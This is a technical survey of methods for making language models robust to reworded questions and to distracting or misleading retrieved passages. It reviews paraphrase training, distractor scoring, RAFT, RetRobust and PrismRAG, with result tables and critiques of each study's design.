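| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.80% | 73.73% | 37.31% | 81.51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.64% | 71.17% | 38.05% | 81.88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.90% | 75.68% | 44.64% | 90.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.83% | 71.11% | 36.53% | 80.89% |
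| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.76% | 51.36% | 46.34% | 60.78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.14% | 50.28% | 49.76% | 65.37% |
| GPT-5 | 9.91% | 26.04% | 8.34% | 17.62% |

If each of five paraphrases independently had a 9.91% chance of causing GPT-5 to make an error on a SimpleQuestions question, at least one would do so on $1-(1-0.0991)^5$, or about 41%, of the questions. If the errors always fell on the same questions, the figure would stay at 9.91%. The measured figure is 26.04%, about halfway between the two. GPT-5 therefore has some questions on which several rewordings can cause errors, and many on which none of the five does.

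DeepSeek-V3 shows the pattern more strongly. A single paraphrase causes it to answer wrongly about 40% of the time, as often as the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. If errors were independent, at least one of five paraphrases would cause an error on about 92% of questions for both models. The actual figure is 87% for Qwen2.5-3B but only 51% for DeepSeek-V3, whose errors cluster on certain questions. Some of those questions may have several correct answers but only one in the answer key, so that a new wording leads the model to a different correct answer. Because of the clustering, trying a few paraphrases per question is worthwhile when building training data, but many more would mostly be spent on questions the model keeps answering correctly.

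These rates depend on the judge, and the paraphraser, which was trained against the same judge, might have learned to produce rewordings that it wrongly accepts. In a check on 100 TruthfulQA questions, with five rewordings each, people accepted 83% of the first rewordings, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% on the full set. Two other judge models accepted 84% and 86%. The similar totals are reassuring, but people and judges may have accepted different rewordings. It would be more useful to know how many of the rewordings that caused errors had drifted, since drifted questions are concentrated among them.

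When Qwen2.5-3B answered TruthfulQA, one rewording from the untrained paraphraser caused an error on 32.9% of the questions, and one from the fully trained paraphraser did so on 48.0%. But over a third of the untrained paraphraser's rewordings failed the meaning check. Dividing each error rate by the share of rewordings that passed gives about 51% before training, 50% after the first stage and 55% after the second. These figures are approximate because the pass rates cover all 790 questions, not just those answered correctly. For this model, most of the improvement came from keeping the meaning, and only a little from finding harder wordings. The second stage did more against Llama-3.1-8B, where the same calculation gives 53% before training and 63% at the end.

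Someone with access to a large model may not need a trained paraphraser. When DeepSeek-V3 received the same instruction without special training, a single rewording caused an error on 50.8% of the TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got right, compared with 45.5% for Hallucination-R1. With five rewordings, the two were almost level, at 84.5% and 85.8%. The trained paraphraser's main advantage is that it is small and takes little compute to run.

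### Fine-tuning on the paraphrases

To test whether the rewordings are useful for training, Yu and colleagues generated several for each training question in SimpleQuestions. They kept those that passed the meaning check, paired them with the original answers, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the pairs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights fixed. They did not check whether Qwen3-8B could answer the original questions, and they kept rewordings whether or not they made it fail, so the data were adversarial only because the paraphraser had learned to write difficult questions.

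For the test, each question had up to eight accepted paraphrases. These are the results with paraphrases by Hallucination-R1:

| Score | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per paraphrase | 21.17% | 26.36% | 14.30% | 16.95% |
| Robust accuracy (every paraphrase right) | 6.08% | 16.93% | 3.79% | 8.06% |
| Accuracy on at least one paraphrase | 38.33% | 35.44% | 24.32% | 23.03% |

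The last row is the reason to think that the model became more consistent across wordings and did not learn new facts. If it had learned many new facts, the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording should have risen, but that share fell on both datasets. Among the questions it answered correctly in at least one wording, the share it answered correctly in *every* wording rose from 16% to 48% on SimpleQuestions and from 16% to 35% on PopQA.

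This argument has a gap, because counting a question as correct when the model answers at least one paraphrase correctly also rewards guessing. A model that gives eight different answers to eight wordings has more chances to be right than one that repeats the same answer. As the answers become more consistent, the model makes fewer lucky guesses, which could hide a few newly learned facts. This is less of a concern for PopQA, since the training questions came from another dataset.

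The gains did not depend on the paraphraser's style. With test paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V3, robust accuracy rose from 5.72% to 18.33% on SimpleQuestions and from 6.09% to 10.62% on PopQA. Paraphrases by Qwen2.5-32B and by Qwen3-8B itself gave similar results.

The experiment can't show that the adversarial paraphrases were responsible for the gain, because it has no control trained on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. This possibility matters most on PopQA, where scoring requires an exact match with the reference answer.

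### Checking the answer against a rewording

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it and check that the same option is still correct before choosing an answer. The questions come from four existing benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every question.

Choi tested Llama-3.1-8B on all three wordings of each question, with the options in eight different orders. A wording counted as correct only if the model chose the right option all eight times. Questions stayed in the dataset if one or two of the three wordings passed, which left 10,274 of 31,610. Unlike a search for paraphrases that make the model fail, this selection also includes questions where the original wording fails and a paraphrase succeeds. But apart from the instruction to keep the meaning, Choi describes no check that the paraphrases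 did so, and a change in meaning is a likely cause of inconsistent answers.

Choi measures consistency by taking the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings of each question and averaging it over all questions. The consistency score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that average, so it rises by 1 when the average standard deviation halves.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: consistency | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: consistency |
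|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 → 0.798 | 2.186 → 2.629 | 0.738 → 0.685 | 1.924 → 2.316 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.697 → 0.735 | 2.663 → 2.854 | 0.344 → 0.405 | 2.728 → 2.617 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.802 → 0.821 | 2.848 → 2.920 | 0.942 → 0.951 | 4.489 → 4.856 |

On general knowledge, Llama's average spread shrank by about a quarter, from 0.22 to 0.16, and its accuracy rose slightly. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral did the reverse. Consistency is a poor goal by itself. Before training, Mistral was more consistent in mathematics than Llama but got only a third of the answers right.

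Llama's gains probably look larger than they are. Choi selected the questions because Llama answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to Llama would make it look steadier on them. Qwen3-4B was not used to select the questions, and its spread shrank by only about 5% on general knowledge, though by 22% in mathematics. Also, at test time only the fine-tuned models received the instruction to restate and check, so the prompt may account for some of the improvement.

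### Altering the hidden state instead of the words

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, avoid writing paraphrases. A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, called hidden states, which pass from layer to layer. Fu and Barez compared the hidden states of 100 instructions with those of ten paraphrases of each, and found that the paraphrase with the worst response tended to lie further from the original. The rank correlation between this distance and the loss in quality was a modest 0.36.

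Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, adds a shift $\delta$ to the hidden state at one layer and treats the result as a paraphrase without words. Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop holds the model fixed and looks for the largest shift that barely affects the model's loss on the correct response:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon,$$

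where $J_0$ is the loss without the shift, $J_\delta$ the loss with it, and $\epsilon$ a small allowance. The outer loop holds the shift fixed and updates the model's weights to reduce $J_\delta$. The limit on the loss stands in for the meaning check, on the reasoning that a true paraphrase shouldn't make the correct response much less likely. But this also rules out the most useful cases, those where the meaning is the same and the model fails. Hallucination-R1 rewards exactly those cases.

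The test used open-ended instructions, not factual questions. A judge model estimated how likely each response was to beat GPT-4's response to the original instruction, and the worst-case win-rate is the figure for the least successful wording. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the method raised the worst-case win-rate from 1.44% to 1.99% on Llama-3-8B and from 0.01% to 1.59% on Mistral-7B. Adding 10,000 ordinary paraphrases to the training data worked about as well, giving 1.77% and 1.64%. With 100 test instructions, none of these differences means much. In a separate experiment that removed parts of the method one at a time, the complete method scored 4.98% on Llama-3-8B, which differs from the earlier 1.99% by more than the method's reported gain over plain fine-tuning.

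In that experiment, when the model was trained on the shifted examples without ordinary fine-tuning examples, the worst-case win-rate fell from 4.98% to 0.30%, and the average over all wordings fell from 17.9% to 11.4%.

### Rewording the answers

Answers can be paraphrased too. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, wanted to teach Mistral-7B the contents of two technical books published after its training data ended. Their method, PA-RAG, gives each question several differently worded answers, 4.6 on average, so that the model doesn't tie a fact to one wording.

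On the first book, the full method recovered 77.6% of the words in the reference answers, and a judge model accepted 93.6% of its responses. With one answer per question, these figures were 72.0% and 84.6%. The gap in word recall was wider when the search failed to find the right passage and the model had to rely on memory (73.4% against 65.8%).

Not all of this gain came from the wording. The extra answers also covered more of the books, raising the share of the first book's text in the training pairs from 84.4% to 93.6%. They also let the same question appear in training both with and without a useful passage. When Bhushan and colleagues kept the multiple answers but no longer let a question appear both ways, word recall fell by 1.4 points.

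PA-RAG was meant to teach the model facts it had never been trained on, which is nearly the opposite of the goal in Hallucination-R1. On 50 questions from Wikipedia pages that were probably already in Mistral's training data, PA-RAG did no better than the untuned model, as expected. A short answer like "1,149 metres" also leaves little to reword.

### Whether the paraphrases need to be adversarial

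In 2019, Gan and Ng came close to directly comparing ordinary and adversarial paraphrases. They made one set of 25,000 ordinary paraphrases and another set that borrowed words from the passage near a wrong answer of the right type. They also wrote a test set of the second kind by hand. One of its original questions was "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", and the correct answer is 2009. The passage also mentions that episodes "have been televised since 1963", so they changed the question to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", and the model answered 1963.

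Training on ordinary paraphrases raised BERT's F1 score on ordinary paraphrases from 87.6 to 88.6. Training on adversarial paraphrases raised its score on adversarial paraphrases from 63.2 to 73.9, but lowered its score on the original questions by half a point. The adversarial gain was much larger, but BERT had more room to improve there, and the adversarial test had only 56 questions. BERT's exact answers on that test rose from 32 to 39. BiDAF gained five exact answers and DrQA, a third reading model, gained one. Gan and Ng tested each retrained model only on its own kind of paraphrase and on the original questions, so they did not find out whether training on ordinary paraphrases would have helped with the adversarial test.

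In a more recent study, *Augmenting Datasets for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Semantic Variations*, Chen, Tang and Sleeman tested how much a rewording should differ from the original. They started with 100 questions and answers about a slowdown in Atlantic Ocean circulation, had GPT-4 write 29 variations of each pair, and grouped the variations by a similarity score. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each group, one more on exact duplicates, and another on unrelated quiz questions.

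On 50 held-out questions in their original wording, the model copies trained on medium-similarity (38% to 62%) and high-similarity (63% to 87%) variations did best. Those trained on low-similarity variations did about as well as those trained on exact duplicates, and those trained on quiz questions did worst. This fits the idea that near-copies teach little and that heavy rewording can change the question. Yet in a second test, which included reworded questions, training on duplicates was not much worse than training on high-similarity variations, so much of the benefit may come from repeated training on the same facts. The scores also measure how similar an answer is in meaning to the reference, not whether it is correct, so an answer with the wrong year or length could still score well.

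## Finding passages that mislead a model

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) uses the example of a question about when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The gold passage gives April 2005. Another true passage gives 29 September 2007 as the date when episodes dubbed by a different company began on the same channel. Given both passages, Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date, whereas an unrelated passage would have contained no broadcast date to copy.

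### Random and topical passages

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared random documents with hard distractors. On MultihopRAG, whose questions each need several documents, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 84% with no distractors, 81% with random documents and 33% with hard distractors. But DeepSeek-R1 fell further with random documents (from 70% to 41%) than with hard distractors (to 63%). The comparison did not hold length constant, so the amount of added text may explain some of these differences.

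Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of topic from that of length in *MUDDLE*. For each of 270 questions about long documents, they added two or four distractor documents to the one with the answer. Topical distractors covered the same subject without answering the question. Random distractors were topical distractors taken from other questions, which kept the lengths similar.

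| Model | Source alone | 2 topical | 2 random | 4 topical | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Topical documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by three to four points more than random ones did, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the results for two and four documents. The other two models showed no consistent gap. The topical contexts were also longer, by 11% with two documents and 6% with four. The extra length probably doesn't explain the result for gpt-5-mini, since adding four random documents tripled the context and lowered the model's score by only 1.5 points.

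A passage that offers a competing answer of the right type may mislead a model more than one that only shares the question's topic. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, hid one record among 300 and kept the total length fixed. Records from the same subject area that described a different attribute did not reduce any of the three models' accuracy. Records in the same format about a different entity, like the sentence about the Westmark Bridge, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 100% to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's from 100% to 96.7%. The experiment was small, and only Claude's drop was statistically significant.

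A few hard distractors can do most of the damage. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled contexts of 128,000 tokens with a mixture of easy and hard passages and varied the share of hard ones. When Qwen2.5-7B answered Natural Questions, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of hard passages. Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the earlier text when it writes the next word. The weights must add up to one, and they grow exponentially with a relevance score. If $p$ is the share of hard passages, the weight on the gold passage is roughly

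$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights that a context full of easy or hard passages would attract, relative to the gold passage, and $c$ covers the rest of the prompt. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that look up information, $b$ was about 340 times $a$. At that ratio, a context with 10% hard passages gives them $34/(34+0.9)$, or 97%, of all the attention that goes to distractors. Adding more hard passages then changes little.

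### Measuring the distracting effect

Amiraz and colleagues score each passage on its own. The model receives the question, one irrelevant passage, and instructions to answer only from the passage or reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage $p$ on question $q$ is one minus the probability that the model abstains:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

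Take two invented passages for the question "How long is the Aldery Bridge?"

- "The Aldery Bridge carries the coast road and has a lighthouse at its northern end." If the model abstains with a probability of 0.97, the distracting effect is 0.03.
- "The approach road to the Aldery Bridge is 620 metres long." If the model abstains with a probability of 0.12, the distracting effect is 0.88.

Amiraz and colleagues classify passages that score below 0.2 as weak distractors and those above 0.8 as hard ones. The score takes little compute because it needs only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

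The measure predicts harm when the gold passage is also present. With the gold passage alone, seven models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families scored between 78.5% and 84.1% on Natural Questions. Adding a weak distractor lowered scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and adding a hard one lowered them by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, lost 5.9 points with a hard distractor.

A high score can have other causes, though. A model may answer from memory despite the instruction, and Falcon-3-3B often failed to abstain whatever the passage contained. Amiraz and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to rank passages for the same question, since these failures affect every passage alike. (The failures can still affect which passages meet their fixed cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8.) They also found that different models rank passages very similarly, and concluded that distraction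 is mostly a property of the passage. But the scores can differ widely between models. One passage about a Willie Nelson song scored 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B and 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B. It is therefore safer to score candidate passages on the model that will be trained.

### Searching for distracting passages

The simplest way to find candidates is an ordinary search. A dense retriever turns the question and every passage into embeddings and ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. The highest-ranked passage that doesn't answer the question is a natural distractor.

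When Amiraz and colleagues searched Wikipedia this way, the average distracting effect fell steadily down the ranking. They then added a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the top 20 passages and reorders them. This raised the distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five positions, probably because irrelevant passages rank highly when they resemble relevant ones. A better search system removes those with only a weak resemblance, leaving those similar enough to mislead the answering model too.

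Better search is still useful because it finds the gold passage more often, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of distracting passages. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases where a reranker put relevant passages first and the model still answered wrongly because distracting ones followed. Gao and colleagues found that removing hard passages from a long context helped about as much as removing random ones, until almost no hard passages were left.

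Ordinary search sometimes returns only passages that contain the answer. For such questions, Amiraz and colleagues built an answer-skewed retriever, which looks for text related to the question but not to its answer. It subtracts the answer's embedding from the question's:

$$E(q,a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a).$$

$E_Q$ and $E_D$ are the embeddings of questions and documents, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer. The real embeddings have 768 dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the question is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the answer "1,149 metres" is $(0, 1)$, the gold passage is $(0.7, 0.7)$ and a passage about the bridge's opening ceremony is $(1, 0)$. Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives a similarity to the question of 0.98 for the gold passage and 0.80 for the ceremony passage. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting the answer from the question gives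 the search vector $(0.8, -0.4)$. The gold passage's similarity to this vector is only 0.28, while the ceremony passage's is still 0.80, so the search now ranks the ceremony passage first.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the skewed search returned nearly the same passages as the ordinary one. With $\lambda = 2$, it returned passages so far off topic that their average distracting effect was 0.08. Even at the chosen value of 1, the search's passages were among the least distracting. Subtracting "1,149 metres" probably also lowers the ranking of passages that contain other lengths, which are the ones likely to mislead a model.

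### Writing distracting passages

A small collection of documents may contain no good distractor for a question, so Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. It wrote four kinds, shown here with invented examples:

| Kind | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Moves on to a similar entity | "The coast road crosses the Aldery Bridge. The Westmark Bridge, further inland, is 1,194 metres long." |
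| Hypothetical | Describes a past or imagined situation with a different answer | "Under the first plan, the Aldery Bridge would have been 900 metres long." |
| Negation | Gives a wrong answer and denies it | "Contrary to a common belief, the Aldery Bridge is not two kilometres long." |
| Modal statement | Gives a wrong answer as a conjecture | "One early visitor thought the Aldery Bridge might be 1,500 metres long." |

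Of the four types of passage, modal statements distracted Llama-3.1-8B the most on average, and related-topic passages the least. Search with a reranker found the most distracting passage more often than any other single method, but another method found a more distracting one for about 48% of questions. Trying all the methods and keeping the passage with the highest distraction score for each question worked best.

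*Domain-Specific Data Generation Framework for RAG Adaptation* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGen, a system that makes training data from an organisation's own documents. A language model writes question-answer pairs, and each pair comes with four contexts. For a question about the possible colours of apples, the fully supportive context lists red, green and yellow. The partially supportive one mentions only that Fuji apples are red. The irrelevant context describes bananas turning from green to yellow, and the misleading one describes the white or pink flowers of apple trees.

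### Checking that a passage does not answer the question

The banana passage contains two colours that are correct for apples, so a check that looks for the answer's words would reject it, although it doesn't answer the question. Such a check can also miss a passage that does contain the answer, such as one that gives "1.149 kilometres" when the answer key has "1,149 metres". Gao and colleagues found that string matching marked 36 correct answers as wrong in a sample of 200 model answers, with mismatches such as "3" and "three". They therefore used a language model to screen their distractors and remove passages that contained the answer in any form.

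Amiraz and colleagues combined answer matching with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. They excluded a passage if it contained the answer, or if the statement "the answer to [question] is [answer]" followed from it. Lee, Jo and colleagues had a language model check first that each distractor left the original question and its answer unchanged, and then that it neither contained nor implied the answer. These checks removed 2.7% of their data.

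For MUDDLE, a model tried to answer each question from only a candidate document's title and abstract, and a second model call compared its answer with the reference. This check can't catch an answer that appears only in the body of the document. A separate word match could catch only some of these answers because it skipped short words and small numbers to avoid false alarms, and either may be the whole answer to a question about a quantity.

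People then reviewed 274 items that had been through this filtering and flagged 42 (15%) for repair. Not all of these were leaked answers, since the reviewers also looked for duplicates, off-topic distractors and questions answerable from general knowledge. The rate is still high enough to justify checking a sample by hand.

The checks matter more for hard distractors than for random ones. If a passage answers the question in unexpected words, a good model won't abstain, so the passage receives a high score for distracting effect. The highest-scoring passages therefore contain a larger share of the filters' mistakes, much as the paraphrases that a model gets wrong contain a larger share of questions whose meaning has changed.

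### Passages that state a false answer

All these filters check for the correct answer, so a passage that states a false one can pass them. For example, Claude wrote a passage for Amiraz and colleagues that was meant as a negation for the question of who started "roses are red, violets are blue". The reference answer is Edmund Spenser. The passage denies that Shakespeare or Byron wrote the poem, but states as fact that the earliest such verses came from medieval French poetry, particularly the work of Pierre de Ronsard. When Llama-3.1-8B was given both this passage and the gold one, it credited Ronsard.

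A careful reader can dismiss the Westmark sentence because it is about another bridge. But nothing in the Ronsard passage shows that it is irrelevant, and a reader who trusted the passage would be right to use it.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared passages belonging to other questions with passages that supported a plausible wrong answer. For each of 500 trivia questions, they combined up to five passages of real evidence with five of one kind, and Mistral-7B answered from five passages out of the mixture. It got 71.4% of the questions right when the added passages belonged to other questions and 41.6% when they supported a wrong answer.

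When the model first rated every passage for relevance and then read the five best, the scores rose to 78.2% and 47.8%, but the gap of about 30 points did not narrow. The top rating was for passages that directly answer the question, which false passages also do. Rating each passage for quality worked somewhat better against false answers, at 51.4%.

Training data should therefore separate the two kinds. An example with a false passage also needs to include a reason to trust one passage over the other, such as its source or date. Otherwise the model has to guess which passage matches the answer key.

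### Fine-tuning on the passages

Tian and colleagues tested whether adding distractors to the training data helps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on RAGen data about food security, once with gold passages only and once with an irrelevant and a misleading passage added. Both models then answered questions using three retrieved passages. The model trained with distractors scored 0.407 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of the reference answer, compared with 0.314 for the model trained without them. The study did not include a model trained with randomly chosen distractors, so the gain may come from practice with any irrelevant text rather than from how RAGen selects distractors.

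Amiraz and colleagues compared harder distractors with ordinary search results. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each one five passages, in three versions of the training set:

- Retrieve uses the top five search results.
- Rerank uses the top five after reranking.
- Hard gives half of the questions a relevant passage and the four most distracting passages from all the methods. The other half get the five most distracting passages and no relevant one.

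They fine-tuned two Llama models on each version, always with the correct answer as the target. The test questions came from the rest of Natural Questions and from three datasets not used in training. Each test set mixed passages chosen in all three ways.

| Model and test set | Untuned | Retrieve | Rerank | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Natural Questions | 37.9% | 40.7% | 39.7% | 42.8% |
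| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 35.9% | 40.1% | 39.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 67.8% | 67.6% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WebQuestions | 41.9% | 42.1% | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 39.3% | 49.5% | 51.2% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 73.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebQuestions | 40.6% | 48.0% | 48.6% | 51.0% |

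The reported gain of up to 7.5% is in percentage points, and matches the smaller model's result on WebQuestions, where Hard scored 49.7% and Retrieve 42.1%. Most of the gain came from questions with no relevant passage, where accuracy rose from 20.7% to 35.0%. When a relevant passage was present, it rose from 55.1% to 58.7%. Without a relevant passage, the model can only answer correctly from memory, so much of the training's effect was to teach it to fall back on memory when the passages don't help. That is useful in a trivia test, but a system that should answer only from its documents shouldn't do it.

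The gains also depend on the test passages. On TriviaQA, the smaller model trained on Hard beat the one trained on Retrieve by 12 points when the test passages were hard, but only by one or two points when they came from ordinary search. With ordinary search results, reranked or not, the larger model did no better after Hard training than after either alternative on any of the four datasets. On reranked PopQA passages, it scored 54.8% after Hard training and 59.3% after Rerank training.

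The experiment also does not establish that the difficulty of the distractors caused the gains. Half of the Hard training questions had no relevant passage. The published test scores imply that the share was only about a fifth for Natural Questions items with ordinary search results, and the Retrieve and Rerank training sets came from the same kind of search. The Hard models were therefore trained much more on answering without evidence. A fairer comparison would give every version the same share of questions without a relevant passage.

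## Training a model to ignore misleading passages

Anyone who trains a model on misleading passages has to decide how many to include, how to order the passages, how often to leave out the gold passage and what kind of answer the model should learn to give.

### Building a training item

The Aldery Bridge question can become at least four different training items:

| Passages supplied | Target answer | What the model practises |
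|---|---|---|
| Aldery and Westmark | "1,149 metres" | Choosing between passages |
| Aldery and Westmark | "The Aldery passage states, 'It is 1,149 metres long.' The other passage is about the Westmark Bridge. Answer: 1,149 metres" | Choosing, and citing the source |
| Westmark only | "1,149 metres" | Answering from memory |
| Westmark only | "The passages do not give the Aldery Bridge's length" | Abstaining |

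The third item is the riskiest because it works only if the model already knows the bridge's length. Otherwise, the model memorises that one length or learns to give lengths that no passage supports.

Abstention avoids this problem but can also reduce the number of correct answers. In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, one of which stressed replying "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient. That prompt gave fewer wrong answers (15.5% against 18.7%) but also fewer correct ones (63.2% against 69.2%). Training on abstentions may well have a similar effect.

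Training targets take the least work to produce when they contain only the answer. *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on answers alone, with a mix of gold and distracting passages, made models more robust to bad retrieval and kept their ability to use good passages. Models may therefore not need a separate step to judge each passage's relevance.

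The number of distractors varies between recipes. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses four per question. They come from the question's own documents if the dataset supplies several, and otherwise from other questions' documents, which are probably easy to dismiss. Training with more passages can raise or lower scores, depending on the dataset. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with either one or three search results per question and tested it with five. Training with three instead of one raised its score from 36.0% to 37.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several passages, but lowered it from 60.6% to 56.2% on TriviaQA.

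The gold passage should appear in a random position, because a model that always sees it first can learn to copy from the first passage. Lee, Jo and colleagues recommend putting the question after all the passages. When an unrelated chat history followed the question, models tended to answer the last message in the chat. The evidence for putting the question after documents is weaker, because scores also fell when long documents came before the question.

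### Two early recipes: RetRobust and RAFT

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) introduced RetRobust, a training method that pairs each question with one passage. The passage is equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result (about ninth on average), or the top result for a different question. The target is always the correct answer. To avoid training the model to make things up, they kept only questions that a version of GPT-3 could answer without a passage. But they trained a smaller model, Llama-2-13B, which may not have known all of those answers.

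Some questions require several searches. To find where Isabella of Bourbon's father died, a model first has to find out who he was. If a misleading passage gives it the wrong name, its next search will be about the wrong man. RetRobust therefore trains on each step separately, choosing the passage for each step in the same three ways. GPT-3 wrote the steps. When a dataset had no intermediate answers to check them against, Yoran and colleagues kept the steps only if five attempts all led to the correct final answer.

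Before training, random passages sharply lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy on all five test sets. After training on 1,000 single-step questions, or about 500 multi-step ones, the model did about as well with random passages as a model fine-tuned to answer without passages. Training on the mixture also made it much more robust than training on top results alone. A filter that discards any passage that doesn't support the model's answer prevented the drop in accuracy without training, but it also discarded useful passages.

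*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) is a training recipe for answering questions about a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. Each training item contains a question and several distractors. A share $P$ of the items also contains the gold passage. The rest omit it but keep the correct answer as the target, so the model has to memorise the answer. Memorising makes sense if users will ask about the same documents, but the benefit may not carry over to documents absent from training.

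GPT-4 writes the training targets. It receives the question, the passages and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that quotes the passages. For a question about the location of the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company, the target quotes one passage that links the family to The Oberoi Group and another that places the group's head office in Delhi, and then gives the answer.

The table shows scores for Llama-2-7B with retrieved passages at test time:

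| Test set | Trained without passages | RAFT, bare answers | RAFT, reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 71.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 4.4 | 25.6 | 35.3 |
| HuggingFace | 42.6 | 59.1 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 60.3 | 83.2 | 86.9 |

On HotpotQA, about 21 points of the gain came from training with passages and 10 from adding reasoning to the answers. On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no medical questions, training with passages and answers without reasoning gave worse results than training without passages, and only adding reasoning produced a gain. (The last three sets test code writing, not factual question answering.) The comparison does not separate the effect of the distractors from that of the gold passages, since RAFT adds both.

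### PrismRAG: altered passages and planned reasoning

Kachuee and colleagues doubted that irrelevant passages from a collection were misleading enough. Their recipe, PrismRAG, has a language model write each distractor by altering the gold passage:

1. Find the names, places and dates in the passage that matter to the question.
2. Write a vaguer version of the question that either passage could answer.
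3. Change the names, places or dates, keeping the length and style similar.
4. Rate the new passage from 1 to 5 for relevance, power to distract and similarity of format. Repeat until it scores at least 4, and drop the item if five attempts fail.

For the Aldery Bridge, the vaguer question might be "How long is the bridge over the Senn estuary?" and the altered passage "The Westmark Bridge carries the coast road over the Senn estuary. It is 1,194 metres long." The original question names the bridge, so a careful reader can still choose the right passage. But if the question were "When did the Aldery Bridge open?", changing only the date would produce a passage that contradicts the original rather than serving as a distractor. The rating instructions require that only the original passage lead to the right answer, which should catch some of these cases.

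The other part of PrismRAG trains the model to write a plan, follow it step by step and then answer. Another model call grades the reasoning and the answer, and the system tries up to ten times to get a good example. These reasoning examples make up three quarters of the 10,342 used for training. Producing all the data took about 80,000 model calls, or roughly eight per example. Kachuee and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-70B for 12 hours on 64 H100 processors.

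The recipe was tested on 12 benchmarks, with 643 questions from CRAG, a set of questions with web pages as sources, and 100 from each of the others. The factuality score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero. The recipe raised the average score from 78.4 to 83.8. Other recipes built from the same seed data did less well. RAFT reached 80.9, and training on bare answers lowered the average to 73.1.

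The gain was uneven across datasets. More than a third of it came from TechQA, a set of technical support questions, where the score rose from 58 to 82. Refusals and unverifiable answers on TechQA fell from 36% to 10%, while wrong answers rose from 3% to 4%, so better resistance to distractors is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher score. The score on FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, fell from 83 to 71, but the score on TAT-QA, another set of financial questions, rose from 77 to 90.

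To separate the effects of distractors and reasoning, Kachuee and colleagues trained on each part alone and tested on CRAG:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused or incomplete | Reported factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 24.9% | 16.0% | 34.2 |
| Reasoning only | 59.3% | 23.2% | 17.6% | 37.0 |
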